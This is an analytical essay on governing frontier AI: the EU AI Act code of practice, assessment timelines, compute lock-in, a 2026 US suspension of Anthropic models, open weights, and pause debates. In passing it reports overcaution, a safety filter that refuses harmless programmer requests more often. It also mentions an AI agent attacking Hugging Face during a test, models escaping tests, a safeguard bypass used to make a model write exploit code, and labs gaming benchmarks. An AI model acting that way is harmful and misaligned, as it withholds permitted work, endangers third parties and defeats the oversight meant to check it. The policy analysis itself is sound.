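The European Union has combined outside participation with legal force. The AI Act sets general duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a code of practice explains how they can fulfil these duties. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others contributed. The experts led working groups, published three drafts for comment from November 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months late.

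This was constructive technology assessment on a much larger scale than van Merkerk's workshops, and it ended in a decision. The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Campaigners complained that this gave the developers an advantage, and organisations representing authors and artists thought the copyright chapter was too weak.

The chapter on safety applies only to the most powerful models. It requires a company to set its risk thresholds in advance, report serious incidents and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

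A few companies had voluntarily adopted thresholds and outside evaluation, and because of the code, European officials can now ask about them. That is influence at the second level. Showing that the code changed a model is much harder, because most signatories already had safety policies. Meta, which refused to sign, could serve as a rough comparison. If signatories began to admit more outside evaluators after July 2025 and Meta did not, the code might be the reason, but so might the difference in attitude that led Meta to refuse. No well-documented case yet shows a company changing a model because of the code.

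Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December the Commission had not fined a company or restricted a model under these powers.

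The Delphi panel thought the Act's success would depend more on enforcement than on its wording, and 80 percent of the panel opposed relying on codes and other forms of industry self-regulation. They were probably right about enforcement, but the wording still matters because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during a test.

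## Whether the conditions for success hold for AI

The European Commission has legal power over AI companies, and METR has access inside one of them. Each has part of what made assessment effective for other technologies. The earlier cases suggest six conditions for success, though each has an exception.

| Condition | Cases that support it | Case that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment comes before lock-in | Danish wind turbines; Danish panels on gene technology | Lie detectors, which Congress restricted after 60 years of use |
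| A decision waits for it | NICE's drug appraisals; the SPICE balloon | Danish panels, which parliament had no duty to answer |
| Someone with power wants it | Dutch meetings on protein foods; the American study of Social Security computers | Britain's debate on modified crops, which frustrated the ministers who paid for it |
| Assessors can see inside the development | The detergent study; outside testing of ChatGPT Agent | NICE, which works from evidence that companies submit |
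| Money or market access depends on the result | German drug prices; American grants for gene splicing | Novo Nordisk, which changed its research after a panel that controlled no money |
| Rivals cannot simply go around it | England's health service, the main buyer of drugs | Danish turbines, which won although foreign makers were free to ignore them |

No case satisfied all six conditions, so they improve the odds of success but are not strictly necessary. NICE has the strongest link to a decision, but it judges drugs after chemists have designed them. The Danish wind turbines changed the technology worldwide with hardly any formal assessment.

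### Model releases and the length of an assessment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. By early September, about 12 weeks later, it had updated both, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). At that rate, a typical report by the US Office of Technology Assessment would have been eight versions out of date when it was published.

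| Assessment | Time taken | Updates in that time, at one every 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average American Office of Technology Assessment report | 24 months | 8 |
| European Delphi study of AI policy, from questionnaires to publication | 18 months | 6 |
| Van Merkerk's lab-on-a-chip exercise | 9 months | 3 |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report | About 2 months | 0 |
| American government review before a model's release | Up to 30 days | 0 |

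The quick assessments answer narrow questions, such as whether a model can find flaws in software. Even these are under time pressure. The American order set the review at 30 days, down from 90 in an unsigned draft, as the privacy association IAPP noted.

Some findings remain useful after a model is updated. A study of how often a model misreads X-rays may be useless after two updates, but a study of what hospitals give up when they sign ten-year contracts with AI suppliers could be useful for years, because contracts change much more slowly than models. Slow assessors can still help if they study ownership, contracts and access to data, and leave the models' abilities to faster testers.

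### Faster assessment, and assessment by AI

AI could shorten some of the work by searching the literature, running thousands of tests and drafting scenarios overnight. But much of the time an assessment takes goes to arranging for people to meet, argue and review drafts. Suppose a 24-month study involves 10 months of research and writing and 14 months of panels, workshops, outside review and approval. If AI cut the 10 months to one, the study would still take 15 months, enough time for five updates.

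Assessors could save more time by cutting delays. A standing panel that already knows the subject can meet within days, and a funder or regulator can decide in advance which findings would trigger which action. Evaluators who work inside a company do not have to negotiate access for each test.

AI assessors also create new problems. If a company's own model helps to judge its successor, the two may share blind spots, and the company has an interest in the result. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but a developer can also train its models to pass them. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories could game the benchmarks in any regulation. Developers also have the same tools as assessors, so if AI doubles the speed of both research at Anthropic and the assessors' work, the assessors are no closer to catching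 up.

Faster assessment would help most with narrow technical questions, where the timing problem is already smallest. It would help less with deciding what people want from AI, because citizens need time to change their minds.

### Spending commitments as lock-in

Companies' financial commitments to data centres are a separate source of lock-in. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on competition with China in April 2026, cited an estimate that big technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI that year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls data-centre construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

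Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a loop in which investors pay for data centres, the data centres make new capabilities possible, and the hope of higher productivity attracts more investors. Governments may respond too slowly to influence the path of AI before organisations depend on it. The argument is conceptual, and Herrera does not test it with data.

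This spending commits companies to using all the chips they have paid for, though it does not directly commit them to one kind of AI, because the same chips can run a coding agent or a model that helps nurses. Suppose a company earns $12 billion a year from agents that work without supervision, and its computing costs $10 billion. If it switched to a safer design in which a person approves every risky step, the agents would do a quarter less work and revenue would fall to $9 billion.

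| | Unsupervised agents | Safer design, if the company can rent fewer chips | Safer design, if a long contract fixes the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Computing | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Left over | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Loss of $1 billion |

The safer design is slightly less profitable when costs are flexible, but it loses money under a long contract. Assessors therefore have a better chance of influencing design if they reach companies before they sign such contracts. Companies have already signed them for many data centres.

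### Few developers and hidden models

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which should make them easier to assess than thousands of farms or hospitals. One agreement could cover them all, and a government could afford to place inspectors in each. The companies also want some assessment. After OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face in July, many laboratory employees signed a petition asking for the means to slow down. Fortune (2026) explained that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules that bind everyone.

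The companies are mostly interested in catastrophic risk. They show much less interest in outside advice on which products to build, the kind of influence that the workshops and citizen panels sought.

AI companies now delay some decisions until an assessment is done, but they usually do the assessment themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work after testing Astra, while Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, since Anthropic had been the more cautious company in public. The models were different, so both conclusions may have been right, but outsiders could not compare the evidence.

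Much of the development is also hidden from the public. Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which the company was using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release the system and described it as one of many exploratory versions. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

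If companies kept their most powerful models for internal use, an assessment at release would never take place, though the models could still speed up research or escape from a test. The European AI Act's exemption for research before a model goes on the market would then cover the most powerful systems. Embedded evaluators are the only outsiders who could routinely examine such models, and most frontier companies have yet to admit them on Anthropic's terms.

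### The June 2026 suspension

A US Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for all of them. In June 2026 several news organisations reported that the department had made Anthropic suspend its strongest models, which was accurate in substance, although the order was narrower.

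The order came 10 days after President Trump signed an executive order that let companies voluntarily submit new models for government vetting before release. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the June action the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the government had given it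 only verbal evidence.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic later tested the claim on other models. Three less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write code that exploited one of them. These are the company's own tests, but if they are right, the suspension barely reduced what an attacker could do.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had checked both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic also promised officials computing power for their tests and earlier access to future models.

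The episode is evidence of great state power. With one letter and no new law, the government cut off customers everywhere from two models within hours. It also changed a product, the third level of influence. The 18 days show that officials and a company can quickly assess and repair a narrow problem when market access depends on it.

It also shows that that power depended little on assessment, since the order came before the joint testing. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff, and called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in a remark the news site PYMNTS reprinted.

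The legal basis was weak as well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that this was the government's first use of export controls on access to an AI model. Such controls normally cover goods or technology that leave the country or that a foreigner obtains. A person who queries Fable 5 receives an answer, but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality. A company sued over the order on 23 June.

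The government has since relied more on requests. On 26 June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers that officials had approved. The security site Just Security argues that the executive order could not create compulsory licensing, because only Congress can authorise it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues, in effect, that companies still have no real choice. Both can be true, because a company that has seen a rival lose its main product overnight is likely to agree to a voluntary review.

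Officials completed the rules for these reviews in August but did not publish them. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unclear which models the rules covered and who had seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the rules while developers of open models were mostly left out. Drug companies know NICE's threshold in advance, but AI developers who have not read the rules cannot design products to meet them.

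### Open-weight models and China

A company can also avoid an assessment by working somewhere else. The easiest way to do this is with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. Amodei argues that such models are harder to keep safe because their developers can no longer withdraw access or update the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters consider this a strength, since no company can control who uses the model.

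Open weights make it nearly impossible to steer AI by keeping a dangerous ability away from everyone. But they also give a hospital or a city an alternative to renting models from a few suppliers, which reduces lock-in and makes it easier to insist on local control.

China is the other route. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026 (Euronews, 2026). The gap may have widened since then, because Mythos, which came later, was a large jump. Chan thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if the contest depended on computing power alone. But American controls on chip exports have not stopped Chinese companies. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that within a year of tighter controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making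 advanced chips for Huawei's phones.

How much this matters depends on what assessors want to influence. An AI agent that can attack power grids is a threat wherever it was built, so rules in one country offer limited protection. But a Belgian rule that schools must keep pupils' data on their own computers works regardless of what companies do in other countries. Similarly, Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops changed European farming for decades, even as the rest of the world planted more of them.

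### Too weak for a risk of extinction?

People who want a pause can accept all of this and still object that a middle path is too weak, because occasional failure is tolerable for hearing aids but not for a technology that might kill everyone. Suppose companies build ten dangerous models and assessors have an independent 90 percent chance of catching each one. The chance that they catch all ten is only about 35 percent. If they have a 99 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that they catch all ten rises to about 90 percent.

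The objection is also about timing. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI study, argues that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers don't know what abilities a model will have until they train it. Once they have trained a dangerous model, other countries could not verify that the developers had deleted every copy.

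One reply is that a halt needs assessment too, because somebody has to recognise the danger and persuade governments to act. Barnett's own recommendations also stop well short of a halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep their production concentrated, develop ways to monitor them, require companies to report on their models, and talk to China. He considers the present cost of these steps relatively small. An assessment office could help with several of them.

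These replies only partly answer the objection. They work if warning signs appear early enough and governments act on them. If the first clear sign of danger is a model that nobody can control, assessment will have failed, and people who expect this are right to prioritize a halt.

### Does steering need the same monitoring as halting?

Barnett also argues that the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI is "largely the same" as the infrastructure for halting it. If so, steering is not a less intrusive alternative, and the middle path loses much of its appeal.

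1. *To steer AI, a government must check how companies train it.* This is true if the aim is to make every developer use a certain safety technique. It is false for much of what people want to steer. Denmark's test station examined finished turbines, and a health service can inspect the AI it is about to buy.
2. *Checking how companies train AI requires monitoring their chips.* Chip monitoring can reveal a large training run, which is what matters for a halt. It reveals much less about the run's purpose, the data or the safety methods. To learn these, a government would need inspectors inside the company. Barnett suggests resident inspectors on the model of the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but as an addition to tracking chips.
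3. *A country will not hold back for long unless it can verify that its rivals are doing the same.* This is persuasive where AI brings military or economic power. It fails where a country benefits from a rule regardless of what others do. The Australian Institute of International Affairs gives the example of requiring a human to authorise lethal force, since an army whose machines escalate on their own endangers itself first.
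4. *A halt requires the same inspections and verification.* This is right, but a halt requires them almost everywhere. One large hidden data centre could defeat a halt, while it would make no difference to a rule about which AI systems schools may buy.

The argument therefore holds for one kind of steering: making every frontier developer in the world train its models safely, with high confidence that nobody is cheating. Barnett exempts approaches that accept much less certainty, such as legal liability or companies' reports on their own safety work. He doesn't discuss steering through purchasing, which needs almost none of the machinery.

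Supporters of a pause and supporters of steering should want many of the same things for the safety of frontier models. Anyone who rejects a halt because it would require too much surveillance has to explain how a strict speed limit would avoid the same problem. Supporters of steering also have a reason to hurry. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five, which inspectors would find much harder to locate.

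### Delayed benefits and foreign rivals

Supporters of acceleration object that assessment keeps useful products from people who need them and helps China. TRT World reports that American officials and technology executives have repeatedly made the argument about China. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) warned in June that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and let Chinese companies win foreign customers.

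Delaying drugs harms patients, and the June order cut off foreign customers overnight, giving them a good reason to prefer a model they could run themselves.

But the June order was a failure of procedure, and a predictable review might have avoided it. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation and told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A 30-day review would delay a model by at most a month, and by less if much of the testing runs while the company finishes the product. Assessment can also speed up adoption, as it did in Denmark, where farmers bought wind turbines partly because a test station had approved them.

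The argument about rivals also assumes that China is racing for the same goal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes evidence that Americans have misread China's priorities, and argues that the story of a race has damaged international co-operation. Neither side can be sure of the other's intentions, which is a reason to talk. Before a dialogue the two governments had planned for September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged them to discuss pacing and share safety research. Rivalry remains a strong objection to a country holding back its most capable models alone for years, but a weak one to a month's review or a rule about what schools may buy.

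### Participation without power

Critics of the industry worry that outside participants lend legitimacy to what companies already intend to do. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can remain independent. Bank supervisors can work among a bank's employees because the law puts them there and large fines back them up, whereas AI evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees around them will eventually apply to join the company. He compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company's fraud came to light.

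METR's November findings are some evidence that evaluators can stay independent of the companies that give them access, because METR's staff published an unwelcome fact about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But a company that can end that access at any time still has power over its evaluators, who may hold back criticism that would lead to them losing it, even if nobody asks them to.

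The objection is strongest when participants can only comment. A useful test is whether outsiders have ever made a company do something costly against its will. Drug companies have cut their prices in Germany under such pressure, and the SPICE team had to postpone its balloon. In AI, the clearest example is Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which a government department insisted on with no panel or evaluator involved.

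If outsiders refuse to take part, as critics sometimes conclude they should, the companies' own accounts of their models would go unchallenged. Outsiders could instead set conditions before they join: a right to publish, a fixed term the company cannot cut short, pay from a source the company does not control, and a regulator who must respond to their findings. Only a law could guarantee the last of these. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.
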